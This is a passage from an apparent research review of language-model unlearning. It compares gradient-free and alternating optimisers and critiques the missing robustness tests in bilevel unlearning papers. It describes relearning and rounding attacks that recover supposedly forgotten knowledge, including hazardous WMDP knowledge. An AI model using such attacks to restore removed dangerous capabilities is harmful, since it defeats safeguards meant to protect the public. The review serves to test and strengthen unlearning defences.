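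They also tried an optimiser that calculates no gradients. It changes the weights slightly in random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$ and estimates the gradient of the objective $F$ from the differences:

$$\widehat{\nabla}F(\theta)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^q\frac{F(\theta+\mu u_i)-F(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i.$$

On average, this equals the gradient of a smoothed version of $F$, the mean of $F$ over small random changes to the weights. Training therefore favours regions where such changes do little harm. Models trained with this optimiser forgot less at first, but their forgetting lasted best under both rounding and 100 steps of relearning.

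The final method alternates between Adam and a gradient-free optimiser, for example 20 steps of Adam followed by 20 gradient-free steps, and always ends with gradient-free steps. On MUSE Books, it resisted both attacks better than SAM, a sharpness-aware method designed to withstand relearning. On WMDP, it also resisted relearning on 40 forget samples better than SAM, but the gradient-free optimiser alone resisted longer attacks better.

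Lang and colleagues call this alternation a leader–follower game, or bilevel optimisation. It isn't bilevel in the sense of BLUR or BLADE, because both optimisers use the same sum of forget and retain losses, apart from the smoothing, and neither loss has priority.

The pattern is better established than its explanation. Lang and colleagues argue that keeping only the sign of each update makes a model tolerate rounding, because rounding maps slightly different weights to the same value. But their optimiser rounds the updates, not the weights, which can still lie anywhere on the grid. A simpler possibility is that sign updates move every weight by the full learning rate at each step, so the total change is large enough to survive rounding.

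Some of the benefit may also come from the training settings rather than the type of optimiser. The new methods used learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, while the standard optimisers were limited to between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. Zhang and colleagues had found that larger learning rates protect against rounding. On WMDP, the new methods also ran for 400 steps instead of 150.

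How much general ability the model loses depends on the forget loss. On WMDP, the average score over three general tests was 53.3 before unlearning. After unlearning with RMU, it was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the alternating method and 41.5 without gradients. With NPO, the order reversed, and the scores were 33.1, 35.9 and 41.1 respectively.

### The tests missing from the bilevel papers

None of this establishes how much knowledge the bilevel methods leave in the model. Asif and Amiri tested OFMU only with queries, and Ahmadi and colleagues report no forgetting scores. The relearning attacks on BLUR and BLADE lacked a retrained model for comparison, so BLADE's 69% combines recovered knowledge with new learning in unknown proportions.

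Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran the relearning test only on TOFU, because the evaluation software they used doesn't support adversarial tests on other datasets. TOFU suits the stronger test well. On the 10% task, a tester could train the unlearned model on 16 of the 20 forgotten authors and question it about the other four, then repeat this with different authors until each had been tested once. The split should be by author, since questions about the same person share facts. The original and retrained models would need to go through the same test, to allow for the question patterns that Feng and colleagues found.

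The test would take very little computing time. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that ten passes of gradient ascent over all 400 forget questions took 1.1 minutes with the smaller model, so one pass of ordinary training should take about seven seconds. Training on five splits for each of the three models would take less than two minutes per attack setting.
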